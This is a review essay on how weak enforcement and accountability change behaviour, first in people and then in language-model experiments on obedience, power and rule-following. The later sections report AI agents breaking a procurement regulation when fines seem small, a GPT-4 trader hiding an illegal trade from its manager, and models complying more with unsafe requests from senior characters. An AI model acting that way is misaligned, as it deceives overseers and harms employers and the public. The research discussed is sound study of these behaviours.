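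An earlier paper in *Police and Crime*, by Cardoso and Resende (2018), found an average rise of only 16%. The two results are closer than they look because Cardoso and Resende used monthly totals. The strikes Mancha studied lasted 8.5 days on average, and a 45% rise over that time would raise the month's total by about 13%.

Strikes don't always have such effects. A 1983 study by Pfuhl, cited by Aziani, found that strikes in eleven American cities had no effect on crimes such as theft and robbery. The Brazilian estimates come from places with armed gangs and very high homicide rates, so they may be a poor guide to quieter places.

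### Who commits the extra crimes

Mancha argues that gangs used the strikes to attack each other. In his model, a gang starts a war over territory when

$$pV - L - p_C L_C > Q$$

where $p$ is its chance of winning, $V$ is the value of the whole territory, $L$ is the cost of fighting, $p_C$ is the chance that the police intervene, $L_C$ is what the gang loses if they do, and $Q$ is the value of the territory it already holds. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the gang holds 40 of it, its chance of winning is 60%, fighting costs 10 and police intervention costs another 30. If the police intervene half the time, a war is worth 60 − 10 − 15 = 35, and the gang keeps the peace. If a strike cuts their chance of intervening to one in ten, a war is worth 60 − 10 − 3 = 47, and the gang attacks. A gang that would prefer peace may also attack because it expects its rival to do the same sums. So the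 loss of the police can make people violent by making them afraid of each other.

Mancha matched the names of homicide victims in Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, with court records. During the 2020 strike, killings rose more in four districts that he classed as disputed between gangs than in the other nine, and people with criminal records accounted for about 69% of this additional rise. But between 43% and 53% of all homicide victims in the city had records, depending on which offences he counted. The finding is also slightly circular, because he identified the disputed districts by where killings of people with records had increased since 2016. The records cover only the victims, since most of the killers are unknown.

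Gang war can't fully explain the rise in murders. By Mancha's account, a single gang dominated Ceará during the earlier strike, yet Guerra estimates that murders more than doubled. But Mancha is probably right that a small part of the population committed the extra violence, and simple arithmetic shows that a few people can cause a large rise.

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 1,000 would steal if they thought they could get away with it. In a normal week, fear of the police stops 900 of them, and the other 100 steal once each. When the police go on strike, all 1,000 steal once, so weekly thefts rise from 100 to 1,000. This tenfold increase is about as large as the one Copenhagen's insurers saw, but the other 99,000 adults behave exactly as before. Average thefts per person also rise tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, which could wrongly suggest that the average person has become ten times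 as dishonest. Even the 1,000 thieves need not have become more dishonest, because they were already willing to steal.

Ceará, a state of nearly 9 million people, had about 205 more homicides during the 2020 police strike than Aziani's model forecast. If each had a different killer who would otherwise have killed nobody, that would be one killer for about every 44,000 people.

A police strike in Finland in 1976 offered a rare chance to see how a whole population of drivers responds when enforcement lapses. Summala, Näätänen and Roine (1980) measured road speeds during the strike. Most people drove as they always had, so the average speed hardly changed, but the number of drivers going well over the limit rose by at least half.

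### What strikes leave out

Police strikes could understate or overstate the effects of lasting impunity. Everyone expects a strike to end, which should deter some people from crimes such as murder that detectives can investigate afterwards. But looters have a reason to hurry, and may commit crimes during the strike that they would otherwise have spread over months. Mancha found that the rise in homicides lasted longer in strikes of more than 11 days, but even those strikes are too short to show whether people's habits or standards would change over years.

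Police strikes also tend to come at times like New Year or Carnival, when police have the most bargaining power because their absence will do the most harm. Governments send soldiers, shops close, and news of disorder brings more people onto the streets. Some people may then loot because they see others doing it. Comparing states with and without a strike accounts for a holiday they share, but not for the panic that the strike itself causes.

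Budget cuts make a cleaner test of reduced enforcement because they cause less disruption. In February 2003, after voters rejected a tax increase, Oregon laid off about 35% of its highway troopers. *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (DeAngelo and Hansen, 2014) compared Oregon's roads with those in neighbouring states. Troopers issued far fewer tickets, and injuries and deaths rose by roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the outcome and the type of road. The effect was strongest in good weather outside cities, where state troopers do most of their work and drivers can most easily speed.

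The layoffs didn't set off riots, and they lasted long enough for drivers to adjust, so the result is good evidence that people respond to a moderate, lasting fall in enforcement. We can't tell from it how many drivers responded, because a few people driving very fast could have caused most of the extra deaths, as in Finland.

### Rules that nobody enforces

Some enforcement remained in all these cases, but until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets completely. From 1997 to 2002, diplomats from 146 countries ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million in fines.

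Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted diplomats' unpaid parking tickets by country. Kuwait's diplomats averaged about 250 each per year and Egypt's about 140, while those from Norway, Sweden, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom had none. Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt tended to have more unpaid tickets. They all worked in the same part of Manhattan, where parking is scarce, so they faced a similar temptation to park illegally.

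Fisman and Miguel interpret this as evidence that people bring the norms of their home country with them. But the diplomats may not have been equally unaccountable. An ambassador who expects questions from a strict foreign ministry or a hostile newspaper at home has reasons to park legally, whatever New York's police do. Foreign ministries also choose whom to send, and a country where connections matter more than conduct may send people who would park illegally anywhere. An average of 250 tickets may also be due to a few diplomats who got far more tickets than their colleagues.

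In November 2002, New York City began removing diplomatic number plates from cars with more than three unpaid parking tickets. Unpaid violations fell by about 98%, and Kuwait's average dropped below one per diplomat a year. Such a fast improvement suggests that diplomats had parked illegally because they faced no penalty, rather than because immunity had lastingly changed them, though such a change may have persisted and affected other behaviour.

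A German church tax allows a comparison between individuals instead of countries. Protestant parishes in Bavaria charge members a small local tax based on income and ask them to work out what they owe. For years the church neither checked the payments nor punished anyone who didn't pay. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) uses records of what members owed and paid. About one in five paid at least the full amount, and the rest paid too little or nothing.

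Many of those who complied paid exactly what they owed. Someone who wanted to support the parish would more likely give a round sum, so this suggests that they felt a duty to follow the rule. Some may have believed that the church was checking, which would make them look more dutiful than they were. The researchers then sent randomly chosen members letters saying that the church might audit them. Payments rose, and the threat did not seem to discourage people who had been paying voluntarily.

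Most people here broke the rule by skipping a small payment to a parish, whereas only a tiny minority commits extra crimes during a police strike. The difference probably has more to do with the act than with the people. Few of the evaders would have considered themselves dishonest, and some may have seen the payment as a donation. The number of people who misbehave when they expect no punishment therefore depends heavily on how bad the behaviour seems to them.

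### Mayors who can't run again

Unlike the diplomats and taxpayers, office-holders have power over other people, and term limits can change how accountable they are without changing what they control. A Brazilian mayor may serve at most two consecutive terms. In the second term, the mayor has the same budget and staff but can't be voted out at the next election.

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses audit reports from a federal programme that selects municipalities by public lottery. Random selection avoids the bias that arises when auditors choose places where they suspect fraud. The reports showed how much federal money had gone missing through rigged tenders, false invoices and similar methods. Mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not.

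Although a lottery determined which mayors were audited, second-term mayors still differed from first-term mayors in other ways. They had already won re-election and had four more years to learn how to steal. To account for these differences, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who later won a second term, and separately with first-term mayors who had already held other political offices. The gap in corruption remained. It was larger where voters had less information and courts were less likely to punish corruption, which suggests that elections restrain corruption more when other checks are weak.

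This comparison between mayors is some of the best evidence that losing accountability makes powerful people behave worse, because the mayors all have nearly the same power. It agrees with Rus's experiment, in which expecting an interview restrained leaders who could fire people. But the effect is limited, since mayors who had reason to worry about the next election still stole almost three-quarters as much as those who did not.

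Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used the same lottery to study the effect of increased oversight in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*. They compared previously audited municipalities with those facing their first audit. Past audits reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against local officials about 20% more likely. Using a model of politicians' choices, they concluded that audits worked mainly by making officials more afraid of the courts, and less by making them afraid of voters.

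### Audits of village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly assigned oversight across more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In some villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

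To measure the missing money, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. About 28% of the spending was missing in villages without the promised audit and about 19% in villages with it. In other villages Olken encouraged residents to attend meetings where officials had to account for the money, but this made little difference on average.

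Most of the theft continued even when an audit was certain. Officials who kept their paperwork in order may have expected to escape punishment. In audited villages, they also adapted by giving more of the project jobs to their relatives, which is harder for an auditor to object to than missing gravel. Measuring only the missing money would therefore overstate how much conduct improved.

Olken chose at random which villages were promised an audit, so the promise must have caused the drop in theft. But the experiment changed oversight for people who already held office, so it doesn't show that holding office had made them dishonest.

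### Autocrats nobody can remove

Mayors answer to courts and auditors even in their last term, but a dictator may answer only to the generals and party officials who could overthrow him. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed far fewer. The people around a dictator are therefore usually the main check on him.

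Svolik distinguishes between dictators whose allies can still threaten a coup and "established" ones who have so much power that this threat is no longer credible. A dictator becomes established through small steps, such as promoting a loyal officer or sidelining a rival. Each step is ambiguous and a failed coup is dangerous, so the allies may tolerate these steps until they are too weak to act.

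The standard example is Stalin's purge of his colleagues. In 1934 the Soviet Communist Party elected 139 full and candidate members to its Central Committee. Within a few years the regime had arrested and shot 98 of them, according to a later speech by Khrushchev. The killings were partly a cause of Stalin's impunity, as well as a possible result of it, because they ensured that his colleagues could never remove him.

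Larger samples have the same problem. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships*, found that repression tends to increase as a leader takes personal control of the party, the army and appointments. But leaders willing to use violence may be better at taking that control, and those who try and fail drop out of the data. Researchers can't randomly assign dictatorships, so selection is a much bigger concern here than with Brazilian mayors.

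Leopold II's rule allows a rough comparison of how the same person governed with more and with less accountability. He was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and for more than twenty of those years he also ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues discuss him in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In Belgium he depended on ministers and a parliament, and the country gained wider voting rights and laws to protect workers. In the Congo he depended on a small armed force and the officials who ran it. These soldiers and officials forced people to collect rubber, took hostages, and mutilated or killed those who collected too little. Historians estimate that the population fell by millions.

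Leopold's character can't explain the difference, since the same man ruled both places at the same time. Racism might, because he and his officials plainly valued Congolese lives less than Belgian ones. Bueno de Mesquita answers that Mobutu, himself Congolese, also plundered the country for decades while relying on a small circle of supporters. That makes racism a less complete explanation but hardly rules it out, since Mobutu's rule was far less deadly than Leopold's. The Belgian reforms owed more to the parliament than to the king, who may have been just as ruthless in Brussels but unable to act on it.

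## Language models in power and obedience experiments

Leopold's case is unusual because the same man held two very different kinds of power at once. Researchers can set up such comparisons far more easily with a language model, because they can run the same model hundreds of times, change only its role, and compare what it writes. Several teams have used this method to rerun the classic human experiments on power and obedience, or to design similar ones. Their models often behave much as people do, but that may only mean that models are good at writing about people.

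### Simulating Milgram's participants

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had text-davinci-002, an early relative of ChatGPT, write the story of Milgram's experiment one participant at a time. A program supplied the fixed parts of the story, such as the laboratory at Yale, the current voltage and the learner's answer. It then gave the participant's name, for example "Ms. Wagner", and the model wrote what she did next. The model also judged whether she had shocked the learner, refused or stopped the experiment. If she refused, the program added the experimenter's next scripted reply.

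The team simulated 100 participants, each with a different name, and 75 continued to the highest shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The timing was also similar. Of the 25 simulated participants who stopped, 23 did so after the learner began pounding on the wall at 300 volts. One of them pressed a red stop button that the model had made up.

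This match is less impressive than it looks because the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of the original experiment, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on many accounts of Milgram's experiment can reproduce the result without having learned anything general about obedience. Psychologists would normally exclude a volunteer who had studied the original experiment, but researchers testing a model trained on much of the internet have no uninformed model to use instead.

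Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a new scenario, in which participants thought they were testing which voices best keep a driver awake. Whenever the driver drove dangerously, the participant had to submerge the driver in water. After the twentieth submersion, the driver stopped driving and honked the horn, then soon fell silent. As before, 75 of 100 participants continued to the end.

The new story makes word-for-word recitation unlikely, but it has the same plot as Milgram's experiment. The punishments continue step by step, an experimenter insists, and the victim protests at the twentieth step. A model could recognise that plot and reproduce Milgram's result. The researchers accept that testing the same behaviour required some resemblance.

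### Giving the participant a personality

*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) used a similar procedure to test a finding from a 2015 study by Bègue and colleagues, in which more agreeable and more conscientious people gave stronger shocks. One plausible reason is that such people find it harder to let the experimenter down.

The researchers used a list of adjectives to describe the teacher as extremely high or low on one of these traits. They ran each version 50 times on each of three models. The table shows the average stage of the script at which the session ended.

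| Model | No personality given | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

In all three models, agreeable teachers stopped earlier, which is the opposite of what people do. GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers all stopped before the learner started pounding on the wall. Conscientiousness made no clear difference.

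The models had passed a manipulation check, in which their answers to a standard personality questionnaire matched the personality in the prompt. But they seem to have treated "agreeable" as meaning "good", so their agreeable teachers worried about the learner and apologised to him. A model can therefore use the word for a trait as people do without reproducing how people with that trait behave under pressure. The result is also some evidence that the models weren't simply reciting the published research, which found agreeable people more obedient.

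Zakazov and colleagues had to leave out several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept replying that it couldn't pretend. The results therefore describe only models that played the part. The team also compared the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The later version was less likely to give shocks and reacted more strongly to the "most agreeable" description. They attribute this to changes in post-training, which would mean the behaviour doesn't depend only on what a model learned from human writing.

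### Guards and prisoners

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, based their experiment on the Stanford prison study. They generated 2,000 conversations between a guard and a prisoner, using five models and 200 scenarios. The guard's instructions described him as abusive or respectful, or didn't specify a personality. The prisoner was rebellious, peaceful or had no specified personality, and he wanted either to escape or to get an extra hour in the yard.

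Two models failed in most of their conversations, often because one character started speaking as the other. The researchers therefore analysed the 1,200 conversations from the remaining three models, Llama 3, Command-r and Orca 2. To measure antisocial behaviour, they used software to score every message for toxicity, harassment and violence. They calculated the average scores and the share of messages that scored above 0.5.

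The guard's personality influenced these scores most, while the prisoner's goal made almost no difference. The effect of personality is not surprising, since a model told to be abusive is following instructions when it writes abusive messages. More interestingly, antisocial messages also appeared when the researchers assigned only the roles and described nobody's personality.

But even those guards had plenty of guidance. Their instructions always included the goal of maintaining order and control. In some scenarios, the researchers also warned both agents of possible abusive language or told them that the study drew on the Stanford experiment. Zimbardo's guards also had some idea of what the researchers wanted, but unlike the models, they couldn't have read about how the Stanford experiment ended.

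These guards also controlled nothing outside the conversation, so granting an extra hour in the yard changed only the text. If power means control over outcomes that matter to others, the guards had none. A closer human comparison would be asking volunteers to write dialogue for a prison drama. The prisoners' behaviour fits that comparison too. Llama 3's prisoners won yard time in 65% of conversations but escaped in only 3%, and in 91% of the escape scenarios they never tried to persuade the guard to let them go.

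### Requests from above and below

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) mostly used ordinary workplaces and avoided famous scenarios. It used 14 pairs of senior and junior roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and gave each character a short description. Human annotators saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs they checked.

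One agent then made an unsafe request of the other, taken from a collection of prompts that models should refuse. GPT-5 judged whether the second agent complied, counting partial compliance as compliance. The table shows how often the second agent complied.

| Model | Junior character asks | Senior character asks | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 |
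| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 |

All six models complied more often when the request came from a superior, with relative increases of about 30% to 60%. They still refused at least 88% of the time, so they were far less obedient than Milgram's participants. Senior characters were also more persuasive in ordinary arguments, succeeding 18% to 31% of the time, compared with 16% to 25% for junior characters.

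The experiment on unsafe requests had no pairs of equal status, so we can't tell whether the models complied more with superiors or less with subordinates. Schaerer and colleagues found the same weakness in most human studies of power. The judging is also open to doubt, because GPT-5's judgments matched those of human annotators in only about four out of five cases, and it also judged its own conversations. Random errors would affect both conditions equally and couldn't easily create the gap, but GPT-5's errors might not be random if it could tell from the conversation which character was senior.

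The models may also have been staying in character. A model playing a sous chef may comply with the head chef more often because the role calls for it. An assistant with no assigned role might not give a user more help just because the user claims to be a judge.

GPT-5's rate of harmful compliance fell sharply when the researchers told it not to comply with harmful requests, to 0.2% for requests from junior characters and 0.3% for those from senior characters. Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 5.3% of junior characters' requests and 6.8% of senior characters'.

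Vijjini and colleagues compared models at two stages of post-training to find out where the effect comes from. The earlier versions had learned from example answers, and the later versions had also learned from preferences between answers. From the earlier stage to the later one, the gap between senior and junior requests fell from 3.6 points to 3.4 in Mistral 7B and from 1.4 to 0.6 in OLMo 32B. Neither change was statistically significant, and they conclude that the effect comes mainly from the initial training on text and from the conversation itself.

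That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because even the earlier versions had some post-training. The example answers could have taught the models to defer to superiors, or strengthened an existing tendency. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to test the models before any post-training.

The paper also reports that larger models show less of the effect, but this link with size is uncertain. Between the smaller and larger models in each family, the gap fell from 3.3 points to −0.2 in Mistral, from 2.0 to 1.1 in Llama and from 1.8 to 0.9 in Qwen. These figures are inconsistent with the paper's main results, which give a gap of 2.1 points for the larger Llama model, which would mean no decline in Llama, and 3.4 for the smaller Qwen model. GPT-4.1, which is probably much larger than the small open models, had the biggest gap.

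### A coordinator nobody can see

Companies increasingly use groups of agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, coordinates the rest without their knowledge. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) tested whether hiding the orchestrator changes how the agents behave. Each group contained five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different personalities. Some groups had a visible leader, some had a hidden orchestrator and some had neither. The other agents received the hidden orchestrator's edits as updates to "team policy".

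In the 150 main runs, the groups discussed how to respond to a fictional housing system that made increasingly coercive demands, ending with an order to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. The agents could speak publicly or write private notes. Fukui combined the share of private notes with counts of protective and sexual words into a "dissociation index". Among groups with lengthy ethical instructions, this index was about one standard deviation higher with a hidden orchestrator than with a visible leader. A visible leader made no clear difference compared with no leader.

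The index measures only where agents wrote and which words they used, although its name suggests a disturbed mind. Private notes made up 44% of the hidden orchestrators' actions, compared with 11% for the other agents in the same groups. This was the largest difference in the study, but Fukui found it in an exploratory analysis. A simpler explanation is that the orchestrators were told the other agents couldn't directly see their statements, so they had little reason to speak publicly.

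The hidden role had no measurable effect on the quality of the agents' work. In a separate task, all 125 groups found at least one of three errors planted in a software specification. Fukui treats this as a warning that tests of output can miss internal problems, but the results don't show that the difference in private writing was a problem. The study also didn't test whether hidden orchestrators treat other agents worse, which would be the closest parallel to the question about unaccountable people.

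### Helping others gain power

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested what models do when a user wants power. They sent requests for practical help to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. A user might, for example, want a promotion that would push out a superior. None of the requests named a method, so a model couldn't refuse because the method was illegal or cruel.

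| What the request would do | Refused |
|---|---|
| Give the user power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Take power from someone without giving it to the user | 14.5% |
| Give the user power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Shift no power, but touch on another sensitive matter | 20.3% |

The three kinds of power-shifting request ranked in the same order by refusal rate for every model. The refusal rate for power grabs also rose with the number of people who would lose power, from 13.8% for an individual to 41.3% for a whole society.

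If models objected separately to the user's gain and the other party's loss, we might expect them to refuse about 3.1% + 14.5% = 17.6% of power grabs. The actual rate was 6 percentage points higher. Martorell and colleagues suggest this may be because models oppose the entrenchment of power. The gap could also arise if a model refuses only when its combined objections pass some threshold, because two minor objections could then cause a refusal that neither would cause alone.

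When the researchers pooled the three kinds of request, the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step in the user's existing power, from newcomer to established to dominant. Vijjini and colleagues, by contrast, found that models deferred to senior characters. The results may differ because a senior person's request seems more legitimate in general, while a request for still more power seems less fair when it comes from someone already dominant.

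The models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that would shift power and rose by about 40% for other requests. The experiment tested only single replies, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and one automated judge decided what counted as a refusal. In a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning lowered the refusal rate. The models also gained nothing themselves, so a model that refused to help someone else grab power could still misuse its own.

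### One model, many participants

Simulated participants don't differ from one another the way people do. Aher and colleagues also asked simulated participants to guess facts such as the melting point of aluminium. Human guesses had a median of 240°C, and the middle half of them spanned more than 500 degrees. With several of the models, at least half of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, 660°C, so a thousand of them are closer to one well-informed person answering a thousand times than to a thousand different people.

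Giving the simulated participants names creates some variation in their responses, but this may come from stereotypes. In another game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies don't consistently find such a difference.

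Repeated runs are still useful if the question is how one particular model behaves. A company may use the same model in millions of conversations, and sampling it many times is the right way to estimate how often it will comply with a harmful request. The mistake is to treat those runs as evidence about language models in general. If researchers test $M$ models $n$ times each, the typical error in their estimate of the average is about

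$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}}$$

where $\tau$ is how much models differ from one another and $\sigma$ is how much repeated runs of one model vary. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 50. With three models and 400 runs each, the error is about 6.0 points, and even an unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to 5.8. Spreading the same 1,200 runs over twelve models would reduce it to 3.2. The true error is probably larger, because many models learn from similar text and so aren't independent of one another.

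Likewise, if every run uses the same prompt wording, more runs only give a more precise estimate of that wording's effect. PowerBench handles both problems better than the other studies because it uses hundreds of different requests and treats its 24 models as a sample from a larger population.

### What a better experiment would need

A better experiment would give the model control over something that another agent or person needs. An agent with a task to finish needs resources such as computing time or access to files. A model has no use for money, so simply copying the dictator game wouldn't work. Researchers could instead give two agents separate tasks and a shared allowance of computing time, and randomly choose one to divide it. If that agent took too much, the other would fail its task.

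The researchers could also randomly assign job titles to separate the effect of power from role-play. Some agents would have both control of the allowance and the title of manager, some only the control, some only the title, and some neither. If the title alone made agents selfish, they would probably be acting out a familiar role. If control mattered regardless of title, that would be better evidence of a response to power. The researchers would also need pairs of agents with equal control, and an option for agents to give up some of their own share, to detect generosity as well as greed.

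An agent might take most of the allowance only because it was instructed to finish its task. To rule this out, the researchers could make sure that a fair share was enough for each task, and count only what an agent took beyond that. They could also ask the same model, in separate runs, what a fair division would be. Bendahan and colleagues did something similar with students, asking them what a responsible leader would do and then giving some of them power.

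The setting should be ordinary office work that doesn't resemble a well-known study. To check this, the researchers could show the scenario to the model in separate runs and ask whether it recognises an experiment. They should measure what agents do with the allowance rather than how rude their messages sound, and repeat the test with many models and wordings. People could play the same game for comparison. To separate the effects of power and accountability, the researchers could vary whether the agent has to justify its division to someone who can overrule it.

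## Language models under weak enforcement or observation

An AI agent that buys supplies for a company has rules to follow, and its instructions may also show how weakly they are enforced. Researchers can change a few details in those instructions, such as the size of a fine or whether someone is watching, and see whether the agent behaves differently. This tests accountability more directly than role-play as guards and prisoners does. But the model may also infer from these details what its user wants, or that it is being tested.

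### A rule that costs money to follow

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models in the role of Penny, a purchasing assistant in a fictional company's Slack workspace. Penny's instructions were to get good value, and they mentioned tight budgets. A colleague asked which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. A note from the legal department described a state regulation that favoured suppliers with ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management.

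The three uncertified suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified ones charged $5,200 and $5,800, had worse reviews and took at least a week. Following the rule therefore cost at least $2,400. Some versions of the note mentioned random audits and a fine:

| Fine | Chance of being flagged, as worded | Expected fine | Net saving from breaking the rule |
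|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "Unlikely but possible" | $480 | $1,920 |
| $4,800 | "Possible" | $2,400 | $0 |
| $7,200 | "Likely" | $5,760 | −$3,360 |

To calculate the expected fines, the researchers assumed chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, which they didn't give to the models. The small fine shouldn't deter a buyer who cares only about money, because even a certain fine would only cancel out the saving.

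The researchers also varied the wording of the rule. One version required certified suppliers, another neutrally reported that the regulation existed, and a third added that following it wasn't mandatory. They ran each combination of wording and fine 25 times per model. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rule affected the models' choices, since no model chose a certified supplier more than 8% of the time when the instructions mentioned no regulation.

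Averaging the published results across the twelve models gives these rates of compliance:

| Wording | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

The paper's introduction overgeneralises when it says that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in all the models tested. When the rule was firmly worded, five models still complied 100% of the time under the small fine: GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4, and these two Google models account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Several of the other drops were only a few runs out of 25.

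With neutral wording, the small fine lowered compliance in more models, nine of the twelve. Grok's compliance fell from 60% to 8%, though the fine hadn't affected it when the rule was firm. When the rule was optional, the same fine instead raised compliance in ten models, most of all in GPT-OSS, where it rose from 0% to 74%.

### Deterrence, a price or a hint

Okamoto and colleagues compare the harmful effect of the small fine with a finding from Gneezy and Rustichini's (2000) study of daycare centres. After the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Okamoto and colleagues argue that standard deterrence theory can't explain such a result, since adding a penalty should never make breaking a rule more attractive.

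Deterrence could explain both why a small fine reduced compliance with a firm rule and why it increased compliance with an optional one. A fine can reduce compliance if it is smaller than the penalty the model expected. Breaking a legal requirement that states no penalty might lead to prosecution or lost contracts, and a note saying that audits are unlikely and the fine is $2,400 replaces this vague threat with a small one. A model has little reason to expect any penalty for ignoring an optional rule, so the same note makes the expected penalty larger.

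The price explanation fits this pattern too, because an optional rule creates little sense of duty for a fine to weaken. To separate this explanation from deterrence, researchers could ask the same models, in separate runs, to predict the penalty when the note doesn't mention one. If they predict a small one, deterrence can't explain the fall.

The researchers tested the price explanation by replacing the word "fine" with other words. With neutral wording and a medium penalty, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the note called the payment a "fine", 60% for "surcharge", 48% for "penalty" and 28% for "charge". These results only partly support the idea that commercial language makes the rule seem less binding, because "surcharge" is a commercial word too, yet it produced more compliance than the legal word "penalty". With 25 runs for each word, the gap between "fine" and "charge" may also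 be partly luck.

The note could also work as a hint. The firmly worded version describes what will happen "if we're caught", which suggests that the company is considering breaking the rule. That phrase can't fully explain the effect, because the neutral version omits it and the small fine reduced compliance even more there. Still, a legal department that mentions unprompted that audits are unlikely may seem to be inviting the assistant to take the risk.

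Under all three explanations, the company pays the fine, not the model. A model that breaks the rule to save its employer $1,920 is acting more like an unscrupulous adviser than like Gyges, who used his ring to get what he wanted for himself. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how models weigh a user's interests against the law than of whether they would use impunity for their own ends.

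### What colleagues seemed to want

Messages from people at the company also had large effects. In one version, the procurement director authorised Penny to use whichever supplier made most sense and promised to deal with any compliance questions. Compliance then fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. Milgram's experimenter similarly assured some participants that he would be responsible if the learner came to harm. But the director also gave permission, so we can't tell whether the lower compliance was due to the permission, the promise or both.

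Compliance fell most when a colleague wrote to the model that the order was urgent. In that case, with neutral wording and a small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Okamoto et al. conclude that all the models are vulnerable to deadlines. But the colleague also named both certified suppliers and said they delivered too slowly, which amounts to an instruction not to use them. A fairer test would mention the deadline and let the model work out how it affected the choice of supplier.

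News of enforcement had the opposite effect. When the colleague mentioned that the Austin office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar purchase, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92%. The message made a fine seem more likely and larger, but the colleague also said that Legal wanted people to keep the case in mind, so this result doesn't distinguish deterrence from a response to a hint either.

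The models rarely hid what they were doing. In 96% of about 6,700 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its reply, often to explain why the saving was worth the risk. Models may not be so open when they have more to conceal. Okamoto and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure, made an illegal trade and hid the reason from its manager.

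Even a mild question afterwards could restore compliance. When asked to double-check a recommendation, most models kept a certified supplier if they had chosen one, and often switched to one if they had not. This looks like a benefit of accountability. It may also reflect a tendency to change an answer whenever a user sounds doubtful, but that would not explain why the compliant answers were so stable.

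### Deterrence written into a simulation

None of these tests shows whether the effects of enforcement last after it ends. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to address this question. It simulated a small town in which pedestrians controlled by language models decided whether to break traffic rules, for example to escape a fire. In some runs, police officers stood at certain junctions.

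The agents broke the rules 5% of the time when an officer was within three map tiles and 65% of the time when officers were more than twelve tiles away. The paper says that this pattern matches field studies of policing without having been designed to, but the prompts it describes told each agent to treat detection as less likely the further away an officer was, and the risk as close to zero if no officer was present. The simulation shows that the models followed these instructions, not that they respond to police as people do.

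The paper is also inconsistent about lasting effects. It describes the officers' influence as persisting after enforcement ends, yet it reports that on the following day the agents behaved as they did in runs without officers. If the simulation was designed to make the influence persist, observing that persistence would not have been a finding. The next-day result is also weak evidence that the officers had no lasting effect. Once the fire was out, the agents had little reason to break any rules, so violations were already below 10% the day before, with or without officers.

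The comparison agents, which ran without the special prompts, are more informative. When other pedestrians jaywalked in front of them, they followed 58% of the time with no officer present and 42% of the time with one present. The officer always appeared on the second day, so the order of the days could have contributed to the difference.

### Sharing money and choosing not to know

The dictator game removes enforcement, because the other player can't respond. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide $10 with another participant, using ten versions of the request. The most common answer was an equal split, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When models didn't split the money equally, they usually gave away more than half, although a small Qwen model was more often selfish.

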